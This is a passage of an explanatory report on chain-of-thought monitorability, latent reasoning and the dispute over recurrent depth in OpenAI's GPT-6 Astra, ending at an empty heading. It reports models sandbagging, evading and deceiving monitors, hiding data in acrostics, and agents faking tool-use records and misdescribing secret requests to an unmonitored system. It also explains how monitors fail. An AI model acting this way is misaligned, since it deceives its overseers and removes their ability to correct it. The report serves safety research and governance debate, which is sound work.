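To find out which figure was more appropriate, Engels and colleagues removed information about all but the most likely tokens from each blend. DiffusionGemma did just as well on coding, maths and science benchmarks when it kept only the top eight tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%. The researchers then examined the remaining tokens in its responses to 800 prompts from real users. Under the 3% rule, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled one at the same or a nearby position in the final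 text, even in the first drafts. So most of what the model needed from the vectors was guesses about the final text. The top-eight rule left many more tokens unexplained. These may be noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

On OpenAI's monitorability tests, DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same. However, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the one available outcome-property test, so the comparison doesn't cover that kind of monitoring. DiffusionGemma also wrote its long answers in blocks, finishing each before starting the next, and that order alone may account for much of the similarity.

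Some answers showed that the final text can leave out part of how the model reached it. The researchers asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told the model to answer before explaining. By the fourth draft its answer was 9. Over the next three drafts it filled in the explanation below and corrected the answer to 8. In another task, the model had to continue a number sequence but replace a final digit 3 with the word "Gold". It wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and only then replaced it. Someone reading the finished answer would not see that 3, but anyone who saved the drafts would.

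Redwood Research's rules for opaque serial depth are less favourable to DiffusionGemma. Sheffield and colleagues count blends of tokens as opaque, and the model's trimmed vectors are still blends, so the higher depth figure would apply under these rules. Engels and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about this model than a general rule. But a company has to choose an architecture before it can run such experiments, so Redwood's caution is reasonable at that stage.

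Engels and colleagues warn against extending their result to other designs, because DiffusionGemma's architecture pulls its vectors towards the embeddings of real tokens. A large amount of reinforcement learning might make even this model's vectors harder to read.

### Translating vectors into words

Coconut feeds back its final vector without turning it into a blend of word embeddings, so there is less reason to expect that vector to resemble words. Even so, researchers have had some success interpreting small latent reasoners. They used the *logit lens*, which applies a model's output layer to an intermediate vector to see which tokens that vector would make most likely. They also replaced some of the models' internal vectors, and the models' behaviour changed as they expected. But reading a handful of vectors from a short maths problem is much easier than following a plan through thousands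 of them.

Engels and colleagues suggest that when the logit lens stops working, researchers try methods that turn a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. One such method is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which learns to compress that activity into text and then rebuild the activity from the text.

A sentence can help software rebuild a vector without fully describing what the vector does. If an intention to deceive made up 1% of the variation in a model's vectors, a description could omit it and still recover the other 99%. The description might also use words in a way that works for the software but misleads a person. Accurate reconstruction can't establish whether the method reveals intentions that the model has an incentive to hide, which is the important test for safety.

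Researchers can check these tools against written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues suggest testing whether the words a monitor flags as important also stand out when researchers examine the network directly. Combining the two sources can also be useful, as when Anthropic used both the text and the network's internals to discover its faulty answer key.

Better interpretability tools would reduce what a company loses by adopting neuralese, but they would also work on a model that reasons in text. Even for a company that could read vectors reliably, text would still be the safer option, because the company could compare two sources of evidence about what the model was doing.

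## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over recurrent depth

Until September 2026, looped layers were known only from research models and small released models such as Nanbeige4.2-3B. Then a press report claimed that OpenAI had used them in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. For a few hours, many safety researchers feared that a leading developer had begun to give up readable reasoning. The design change now looks much smaller than they feared, but Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and it is still unclear how much the loops contributed to this.

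### What OpenAI has confirmed

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing Astra, the technology news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. The source was an unnamed person "with knowledge of Astra's development", according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

Amir Efrati's report was more cautious than the reaction to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reproduces parts of it in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026). Efrati wrote that the technique improved the model's performance but would make Astra and models like it reveal less of their thinking. He added that this wasn't necessarily a significant issue with Astra itself. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried about what would happen if developers took the technique further.

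About four hours later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X. He said he didn't want confused reporting to set off a race in which companies gave up monitorability. He wrote that OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, had a computational depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that Pachocki didn't deny that OpenAI used recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to the same post.

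Other OpenAI staff came closer to confirming the loops. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of the looped architecture to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at the company, denied that OpenAI uses neuralese models. Tomek Korbak, then also at OpenAI and a lead author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, wrote that it would be one of the darkest days in AI when a leading company trained a "recurrent (or otherwise unmonitorable)" model at full scale, and that "this day is not today". If Astra does loop its layers, Korbak must have meant more than that by "recurrent".

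Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture, but on 5 December *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as only "reportedly" a looped transformer. The claim that Astra loops its layers therefore depends on an anonymous source and on OpenAI's failure to deny it. That is fairly good evidence, because the company quickly denied the stronger claim about neuralese. The claim about depth comes from a named executive who would know the answer but had good reason to reassure people and gave no figures that outsiders could check.

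### What "within a factor of two" rules out

Pachocki's statement suggests that Astra falls short of both Arike's and Roger's thresholds, even though OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. Arike counts five serial operations per layer, so a model needs 2,000 layers between tokens to reach his threshold of 10,000 operations. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, GPT-4 would need at least 1,000 layers for Astra to reach that threshold. GPT-3 had 96 layers, and a tenfold jump in one generation isn't plausible. For Astra to reach Roger's threshold of 100,000 operations, GPT-4 would need at least 10,000 layers.

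Even without loops, one would expect Astra to have roughly twice GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues estimated that depth in ordinary transformers doubles every three to four years, and Astra came out about three and a half years after GPT-4. Their trend comes from open models, so it may not hold for OpenAI's models, but it suggests that Astra's total depth isn't unusual for its time.

The figure doesn't show how many loops Astra uses. A model could put each token through 180 layers by running 180 different layers once, 90 layers twice or 30 layers six times. These numbers are made up, and so are the layer counts for GPT-4 and Astra that circulated in explanations of the dispute. The number of loops matters because a developer might be able to increase it later if the model was trained to work with a variable number.

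It is also unclear what Pachocki was measuring, though the most natural reading is the computation behind a single token. If so, the figure doesn't rule out vector feedback like the full-bandwidth transformer's, or a cache shared between loops, even though both lengthen the hidden chain with every token. Carroll's denial makes deliberate vector feedback unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a shared cache, which an engineer might not consider neuralese.

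Finally, Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, while OpenAI compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, in its monitoring tests. If Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra twice as deep, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. Pachocki's statement is consistent with a gap that large, though nothing suggests the actual gap is.

### Why researchers were alarmed

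Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI had not yet published its tests, but he had already inferred from the press report that the amount of opaque reasoning was limited. He worried most that OpenAI might keep increasing that amount until the model reasoned almost entirely in vectors.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation, and Greenblatt helped to investigate. He said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. The agents had also faked records of their own tool use. He argued that if they had been able to reason at length in vectors, they could have worked out a consistent false account of events without leaving any trace of the planning.

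His colleague Buck Shlegeris likewise said that OpenAI would have the option to "massively increase the recurrence" if it pushed the technique further. Several experts told Kahn they were alarmed less by Astra's own reasoning than by the precedent, which other companies might follow and extend.

Pachocki's reply reassured Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Larsen had first called the report "very bad if true" because he had expected reading chains of thought to produce a lot of evidence about misaligned models. After the reply, he wrote that the architecture seemed to involve "only a minor increase in the opaque serial depth", which he called great news. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but still thought that companies were now in something of a race to the bottom on monitorability. He wrote that others might go further even if OpenAI did not.

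Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, nevertheless sets out the case for calm on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Suppose that working out an evil plot takes 1,000 layers of processing. A model with 100 layers between tokens has to spread the plot over ten passes, and a monitor may notice each time it writes something down. The risk depends on how much processing the model can do between tokens, so 200 layers made by looping are no worse than 200 separate ones. Companies had been adding layers for years without protest. Raschka also thought the reaction was overblown, since looping "is just reusing layers".

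Alexander's example also shows that even modest looping makes reasoning harder to monitor. With 200 layers between tokens, the plot needs only five passes. If a monitor had an independent 30% chance of recognising each written fragment, its chance of catching at least one would fall from 97% to 83%. Adding 100 real layers would have the same effect, but loops take far fewer resources to add. Real layers take up memory and require a new training run, which keeps their number from growing quickly.

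This is why Alexander can be right about Astra without answering Greenblatt and Shlegeris, who were mainly worried about a future model with ten or a hundred times as many loops. He does give a reason to doubt that OpenAI would build one soon. With a fixed amount of computing power, a model that does more work on each token can write fewer tokens, so at some point more loops make it worse. He also asked Anthropic's Fable model to guess the gains. Its guess was 0.03 of a model generation for doubling the depth with loops, and about eight times as much for doubling the number of real layers. A language model's guess deserves little weight, but loop counts have fallen in the larger published projects, which also suggests that adding loops has limited value.

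Alex Mallen, another safety researcher, said that outsiders now have a harder time knowing that OpenAI is being safe, and that this would be true even if the company never added another loop. When people assumed that every leading model was an ordinary transformer, they could estimate a model's hidden depth from its likely size, but for Astra they have to trust one sentence from Pachocki.

### How much harder Astra is to monitor

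OpenAI published its test results on 3 September in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It used the evaluations from *Monitoring Monitorability*, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. One version of the monitor received only the chain of thought, another received only actions and answers, and a third received everything.

On average, the monitor that read only the chain of thought and the monitor that saw everything both did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. The monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra, but not always for reassuring reasons. In one test, both models secretly passed on confidential figures. Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous blocks of code, where the monitor found them more easily.

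Most of the decline comes from Astra writing shorter chains of thought than Sol at the same effort setting, with more of them empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, much of the gap disappeared, but it remained in two sets of tests. In one of them, on health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workarounds as normal ways to organise code, while Sol was more explicit about bypassing a restriction. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate concealment.

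The system card also includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The table combines both sets of results.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon on competition maths, with no chain of thought | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes | AISI |
| Followed instructions about its chain of thought, in chains of 750–1,250 tokens | 60.9% | 16.1% | OpenAI |
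| Followed instructions about its chain of thought, in AISI's version | 93% | 48% | AISI |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor caught from the chain of thought, when the model had orders to evade it | Below 11% | Nearly 100% | OpenAI |

The second row shows a large change from March, when OpenAI called models' poor control over their reasoning a good sign for safety. GPT-5.5, the model before Sol, scored 1.7% on the same measure. In one example, OpenAI told Astra not to reason about a history question. Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

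The last row concerns *sandbagging*, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. OpenAI asked both models to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Watching a model's actions does little to reveal sandbagging, because a deliberate mistake looks the same as an accidental one. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly.

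In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI mentioned that such a monitor was present, without asking Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less and the monitor missed some attacks. Some successful attacks had no chain of thought, even at the highest effort settings. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught all of them.

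OpenAI tested whether Astra could hide long reasoning by giving it maths problems to solve secretly during a coding job. The problems took between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw everything detected this every time. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

Mowshowitz thinks that inference goes too far. He writes that someone plotting a revolution can make good use of a notebook that the secret police will read, as long as they only write down things like the train timetable. His objection is sound, because any work on a secret maths problem was incriminating in OpenAI's test, whereas most of the reasoning behind sabotage could also be part of the legitimate job.

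AISI found that people can generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, although it is more compressed than Sol's and contains more phrases with no clear meaning. AISI didn't test whether Astra evades monitors. It also warned that the maths result may be inflated because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

OpenAI released Astra despite the decline because it judged the model better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use if the model suspects the test and can control what it writes.

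### Did the loops cause the decline?

Loops could plausibly have caused Astra's decline, since they can shorten a model's written reasoning, and shorter chains of thought account for most of the decline. But Astra and Sol also differ in their training data and reinforcement learning, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the architecture. Isolating it would require comparing two versions of Astra that differ only in their loops.

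In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, and "fairly confident" that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly. Korbak extended the claim to monitorability as a whole, attributing its decline to a jump in intelligence. Pachocki gave three reasons for the decline in an essay called *An Alien Mind*: models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pre-training makes them smarter even when they don't write out any reasoning.

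The system card's denial covers only Astra's control over its chain of thought, not its ability to do without one. OpenAI found that the two rose together in Astra, but they can have different causes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), which OpenAI published on 10 November, reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase control. Ability without a chain of thought improves with lower *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and with "some architectural changes". So the loops could have reduced how much reasoning Astra needed to write, even if OpenAI is right that they didn't give it more control over that reasoning.

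A rough calculation suggests how large that effect might be. In Thinking Machines' experimental model, using loops to roughly double the depth multiplied the time horizon without a chain of thought by 2.3. AISI's figure for Astra is 8.6 times its figure for Sol. If Astra were twice as deep as Sol and gained as much from the extra depth, loops would account for a factor of 2.3 and other changes for the remaining factor of 3.7. Both assumptions are shaky, since OpenAI hasn't revealed either model's depth and the two tests used different tasks. Still, loops could have contributed to the improvement without being its main cause.

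Mowshowitz also doubts that general progress explains everything. He would have expected a maths horizon of five to nine minutes based on Astra's overall ability. He adds that OpenAI's research in March found that reinforcement learning reduces models' control over their reasoning, whereas Astra's control rose during training. He suspects some combination of loops, indirect training pressure on the reasoning, and training data that now contains many discussions of how companies monitor chains of thought. There is little direct evidence for any of these, and contamination could account for part of the jump in the maths score.

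Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's explanation is the most worrying. A company could remove loops from its next model, but it can't avoid making its models more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* collects evidence that models with better perplexity are consistently more able to work without written reasoning. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing", and Mowshowitz doubts that the method will survive another year without work to save it. If they are right, keeping the ordinary transformer would keep the text readable but preserve little of its value for safety.

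The November study measures how well models can control their reasoning and how capable they are without it, which are only indirect signs of how easily a monitor can catch misbehaviour. In some tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

### The next model

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitors, according to the overview that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Monitors that also see the model's actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

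Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour that contained violations. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. By contrast, OpenAI had found in its earlier research that monitors did better when they could read the reasoning.

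The system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. The reasoning may have persuaded the monitor that the violations were legitimate. OpenAI had seen something similar in September, when Astra secretly sent requests to an unmonitored system, described this as a limited test, and got past a monitor that saw everything. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. AISI couldn't easily check this, because OpenAI had asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models for the time being.

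In September, OpenAI had promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that its models were aligned. It didn't say where the limit was, so outsiders can't tell how close GPT-6.2 Astra came to it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the GPT-6.2 system card, the company says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

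### Astra and the forecasts

If Pachocki's figure covers everything that passes between tokens, Astra isn't neuralese by any of the strict definitions. It would fall well below both Arike's and Roger's thresholds, and AISI's readers could generally follow its text, which Roger's test also requires. Astra might still count as neuralese in Schulz's market if its design set no limit on the number of loops, even if OpenAI always chose two.

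In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain develops neuralese in March 2027. Larsen initially thought that this had happened sooner in the real world. But the story's Agent-3 has unlimited vector feedback and an opaque memory, and neither OpenAI nor The Information has reported anything to suggest that Astra has either. The prediction has not come true early, and March 2027 has not yet passed.

Astra better fits the broader worry about oversight in the scenario. Its compressed style and its ability to leave out incriminating details when told to are mild forms of the two substitutes for neuralese that Kokotajlo and colleagues named. In the scenario, monitoring fails partly because Agent-3 has to monitor Agent-4, which is more capable. In AISI's test, the monitor was the newer model and could read every word, but it still missed half of the violations.

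## Competition between developers, and proposals to keep reasoning readable

Much of the alarm about Astra concerned what other companies would do next. Many people who expect neuralese think competition will push developers into it, even if every one of them would rather keep reasoning readable. The argument has three premises:

1. Opaque reasoning gives a developer a large advantage.
2. Its rivals can adopt opaque reasoning too.
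3. No developer will bear the loss of holding back alone.

*Caution*, an opinion column published in Mint the week after Astra's launch, accuses OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of starting such a race for a commercial edge.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two evenly matched developers each choose between reasoning in text and reasoning in vectors. Readable reasoning is worth 2 to each. A developer that switches to vectors alone gives up that 2 but gains a lead worth 3, and its rival loses 3. If both switch, neither has a lead. The table shows one developer's payoff when a lead is worth 3 and when it is worth 1. The numbers are illustrative.

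| Size of lead | This developer's choice | Rival keeps text | Rival switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Keep text | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | Switch | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | Keep text | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | Switch | 1 | 0 |

If the lead is worth 3, switching is better for each developer whatever its rival does, so both switch and get 0 each instead of the 2 they would get if both kept text. If the lead is worth only 1, both developers keep text without needing an agreement, because that is better for each of them whatever the other does. In this game, switching is better only if the lead is worth more than readable reasoning, so the argument depends mostly on the size of the lead.

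The value of readable reasoning matters just as much, but each developer counts only the benefit to itself. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Astra is hard to monitor* that the public benefits too, so companies will by default sacrifice too much readability. If readable reasoning were worth another 10 to everyone else, a lead worth 3 would still make both developers switch to opaque reasoning.

The developer's own benefit from readable reasoning could rise or fall. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects monitoring to become a bottleneck for responsible developers soon, because the same small flaw does more harm in a more capable model. Mowshowitz thinks irresponsible developers would quickly face the same problem, since few people would use an unreliable system that nobody could monitor. But if models keep getting better at leaving things out of their written reasoning, as Astra did, that reasoning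 becomes less useful to developers, and a smaller performance advantage is enough to justify switching to opaque reasoning.

The game also treats the choice as final, whereas a real rival could respond. Suppose the payoffs are per year, and the rival notices the switch and copies it after four months. The developer that switched first gets 3 for a third of the year and 0 for the rest, for a total of 1, compared with 2 if both had kept text. It would have to stay ahead for more than eight months to benefit in the first year. The easier opaque reasoning is to copy, the less a developer gains by going first, as long as it expects its rivals to find out. The prospect of being copied is a weaker deterrent if a few months' lead could settle the race for good, as the executives in *AI 2027* fear.

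### How large a lead?

Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that looped transformers have matched ordinary ones while using 50–90% less computing power, in studies he doesn't name. In the controlled SMELT experiments, the saving was only 6.8–18.0% of training computation.

If the computing power available for training grows fivefold a year, an 18% saving puts a developer about six weeks ahead of where it would otherwise be. A 6.8% saving puts it about two weeks ahead, and a 90% saving would put it 17 months ahead.

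A leading company will give up six weeks, even though that much time could matter in a close race. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Business Standard. No incident had forced the delay, and Anthropic didn't make it conditional on other developers delaying too.

These estimates cover only looping. Full neuralese might give a developer a much larger lead, but it isn't yet available. In *The Specter Of Neuralese*, Scott Alexander argues that a model could in principle loop until it had solved a problem, but that nobody can currently train one to do this. If someone found a way, the published results on small models would be of little use for estimating the benefit.

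### What the rivals have done

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reportedly discussed recurrent depth. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news report, credits this claim to TechCrunch, which credits it to The Information's original story on Astra, *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*. "Discussed" could mean anything from reading a paper to planning a training run. It would be odd if neither company had talked about a published technique, especially since Google DeepMind researchers devised the measure of opaque serial depth. The claim is therefore almost no evidence that either company has adopted recurrent depth.

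Neither company appears to have said publicly whether its models loop their layers. Staff from both, and from OpenAI, signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues on preserving monitorability. After the Astra report, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called the chain of thought "our best current tool for safety & interpretability". He wasn't too worried about models with twice GPT-4's depth, but he worried that they might lead gradually to models with many loops. These are his own views and don't commit Google to anything.

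Anthropic has damaged its models' reasoning text by accident, not to gain a competitive advantage. *Astra is hard to monitor* cites a company risk report on how Anthropic unintentionally applied training pressure to the chain of thought. Mowshowitz suggests this may be why Claude models had much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models did, until Astra caught up.

Developers that publish their models' weights were using loops before the Astra story. Raschka compares Astra's reported design with Nanbeige4.2-3B, and Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini two months after Astra. But both are small models with two or three passes, and the timing gives no reason to think their developers were copying OpenAI.

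This record is evidence against the claim that no developer will hold back alone. OpenAI staff say the company limited Astra's loops to keep the reasoning legible. Business Standard reports that the company also says its pause in training and evaluation in September set it back against competitors. However, these sacrifices were all small or temporary, and no developer has yet had to turn down a method that would put it a year ahead.

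### Voluntary norms

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum recommended a norm that, all else equal, developers should prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long serial reasoning, until interpretability methods can provide similar insight. If an opaque model is much better or cheaper, all else isn't equal, and the norm no longer clearly applies. Nobody inspects compliance either, so a company could decide in private that it had complied.

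When the Astra story broke, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if it was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. People disagreed about where that line was. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* argues that flat prohibitions work best, precise numerical thresholds are weaker, and ambiguous thresholds are barely taboos. A rule against passing vectors from one token to the next would be a flat prohibition, while OpenAI's promise about monitoring is an ambiguous threshold because its limit is unstated.

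So far, enforcement has consisted of an outcry after a leak. Dean Ball of OpenAI compares this to settling questions about a public company's finances by arguing on social media when the company could publish audited accounts. Mowshowitz replies that outsiders without trustworthy information can do little better than panic at an apparent violation.

In the game with a lead worth 3, switching makes a developer better off by 1 whatever its rival does, so the expected penalty from an outcry would have to exceed 1 to deter switching. If outsiders were certain to discover the switch, a penalty slightly above 1 would be enough, but if they had a one-in-four chance, it would have to exceed 4, which is more than the lead itself is worth.

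Some people at OpenAI doubt that the industry should coordinate around readable text. Joshua Achiam argues that the chain of thought was always too fragile to be a long-term safeguard, and that any strategy that depends on it will eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replies that this is no reason to break something useful before there is a replacement. Shavit seems right about the choice of architecture. Achiam's warning is more relevant to a company that keeps the text but relies on it too heavily, as Mowshowitz accuses OpenAI of doing.

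### Disclosing how much a model can hide

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published nine days after the Astra story, recommends that companies regularly report the rough range of opaque serial depth across their most capable models, so that this information doesn't have to come from leaks. Outside evaluators would check the figures. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as good as the best public model of six months earlier. They would include internal prototypes, because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built a product around it.

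The evaluators wouldn't necessarily need to see the architecture. Redwood thinks they could interview employees and give them a confidential way to report false statements. A company could also state its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, such as "three times as deep as Gemma 3 27B", which would tell rivals little about how it built the model. This partly addresses another of Achiam's concerns, that publishing technical methods helps competitors copy them.

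Because depth is only a proxy, Redwood also suggests comparing a model's progress with and without a chain of thought. Suppose that in past models, each point gained without a chain of thought came with about one point of overall improvement on the same index. If a new architecture added six points without a chain of thought but only two overall, it would be improving hidden reasoning disproportionately, whatever its depth. (These figures are invented.)

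Under the proposal, companies would also share what they know about monitorability, perhaps every six months, and give outside experts the unredacted results. Ideally they would run stress tests, in which researchers train a model to carry out a forbidden side task and see whether a monitor reading its reasoning can still catch it. Each company would publish its policy on trading off performance against monitorability, and roughly what fraction of its research computing and staff it devotes to opaque architectures. Publishing that fraction could give outsiders some warning before an opaque model existed.

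Interviews are the weakest part of the verification. They work only if the employees know the whole design and are willing to contradict their employer, and a small team could keep a prototype secret. Redwood also acknowledges a technical gap, since agents could communicate without text by exchanging parts of their key-value caches, which would hardly increase depth.

Disclosure would make a secret lead harder to keep, though it wouldn't stop any developer from switching to opaque reasoning. It could even encourage switching, since other companies might follow after a report that one had tripled its model's depth. Accurate figures still seem safer than rumours. In September, safety researchers spent hours arguing over a question that one verified figure could have settled within minutes.

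### A shared limit on depth

Developers could go further and agree on a maximum depth. Kahn reports that Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, and said it would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will.

The hardest detail to specify is where to set the limit. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites research suggesting that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task it can do without a chain of thought. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the task length by about six. Thinking Machines got a factor of only 2.3 when it roughly doubled a model's depth with loops. The essay also cites Joey Yudelson's estimate that it would take 6–8 times as many layers to double a model's ability to evade monitors in SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage tests. A limit of twice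 today's depth would be too lax if the 1.3 figure is right and stricter than necessary if Yudelson's estimate is. The essay expresses doubt about the 1.3 figure and predicts that loops will have a weaker effect than new layers.

A limit would also have to cover the number of loops a model could run if its settings were changed. Huginn's developers rarely used 64 loops in training, yet the finished model could use that many effectively. If the limit applied only to the number of loops in use, a company could comply one day and raise the number the next. Redwood Research considers the maximum depth used in practice the most important figure to track, but says the maximum a model could readily use is also informative.

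Companies could also use distillation to get around a limit, by letting a deep, opaque model solve problems internally and training a shallow model on its written answers. Only the shallow model would have to comply, but Redwood warns that it might inherit some of the deep model's dangers. Companies would therefore have to report which models' answers they had trained on.

Anyone with the technical skill can calculate the depth of an open-weight model, but nobody can prevent users from running more loops after its release. For closed models, enforcing a depth limit would depend on the same interviews and outside evaluators as enforcing disclosure, and developers would have a stronger incentive to mislead.

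### Legislation

Mowshowitz wrote after the Astra story that laws might be necessary to prevent a race to the bottom, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s new reasoning technique alarms AI safety experts* (2026). In *Astra is hard to monitor*, he writes that companies are unlikely to stay at low depth by choice if high depth works better. A government could ban a particular technique if it was too tempting otherwise, though he expects such a ban to have the same problems as a full pause in AI development, on a smaller scale. He considers government action the best solution but doubts that governments have the necessary institutions, so he wants companies to make explicit commitments in the meantime.

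Ball thought the claim that OpenAI was "doing neuralese" was false, but he drew a similar lesson from the dispute. He wants legislation under which independent experts examine companies' architectural decisions and report candidly to the government and the public. Such a law would be less likely than a ban on a specific technique to become outdated when researchers invent a new one. Pachocki has also called for mandatory safety standards, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

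The European Union already has a reporting channel that could be adapted. Companies that have signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the report covers evaluations, safety measures and outside evaluators' findings, and must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. As TNW points out, inputs and outputs are what would remain if a model stopped reasoning in text, so the samples alone wouldn't let an official examine hidden reasoning. Because the deadline is tied to market release, the reports could also leave out a model that a company used only internally.

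Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to Business Standard. A developer that reported honestly could meet those requirements with a model that reasoned entirely in vectors. Even a national law wouldn't bind foreign competitors, which is a serious weakness if fear of losing to them drives the race.

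### Pachocki's limits on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed limiting capability instead of architecture. He wants developers to agree not to exceed certain capability levels, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He gave "the development of a successor to CoT monitors" as an example of a suitable milestone, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

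A perplexity of 4 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Pachocki gave the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's main evaluation data as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities would be 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm is between 0.68 and 0.70, which would be a perplexity of about 2.0.

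Models with lower perplexity tend to need less written reasoning, so a perplexity limit could slow the decline in monitorability even among ordinary transformers, which a depth limit would miss. It would also remove part of the incentive to use loops or vector feedback. Both help a model predict text, but a developer already at the limit couldn't use that improvement to get further ahead, though it might still save money.

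However, a developer could replace all of a model's reasoning text with vectors and stay within the perplexity limit. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, and the same would presumably be true of latent reasoning learned through reinforcement learning. To prevent this, the limit would have to be combined with a rule on depth or with one of the "other measurements" that Pachocki leaves open.

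Verification would be difficult too. OpenAI calculated its figures on text from its own internal code, which outsiders can't use to check them. Other companies have different test and training data, and perplexities aren't directly comparable between models that divide text into different tokens. An independent body could keep a secret test set and convert every score to bits per character, but it would need access to each company's unreleased models and would have to ensure that no company had trained on the test set.

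Someone would also have to decide when a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring was good enough, and the companies waiting to cross the limit would have a strong interest in the answer. Greenblatt warned in September that methods based on a model's internals might overtake chain-of-thought monitoring within a year only because chain-of-thought monitoring had lost nearly all its value. A successor should therefore have to match what chain-of-thought monitoring could do before it lost that value.

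OpenAI published its perplexity figures even though they help competitors see where it stands. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that it also called on others to do the same. Altman described Pachocki's post as "the most important thing OpenAI has published in a while". But The Vanguard USA found no mention of another developer agreeing to the proposal, either in the post or in TechCrunch's report on it.

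### The proposals of 30 November

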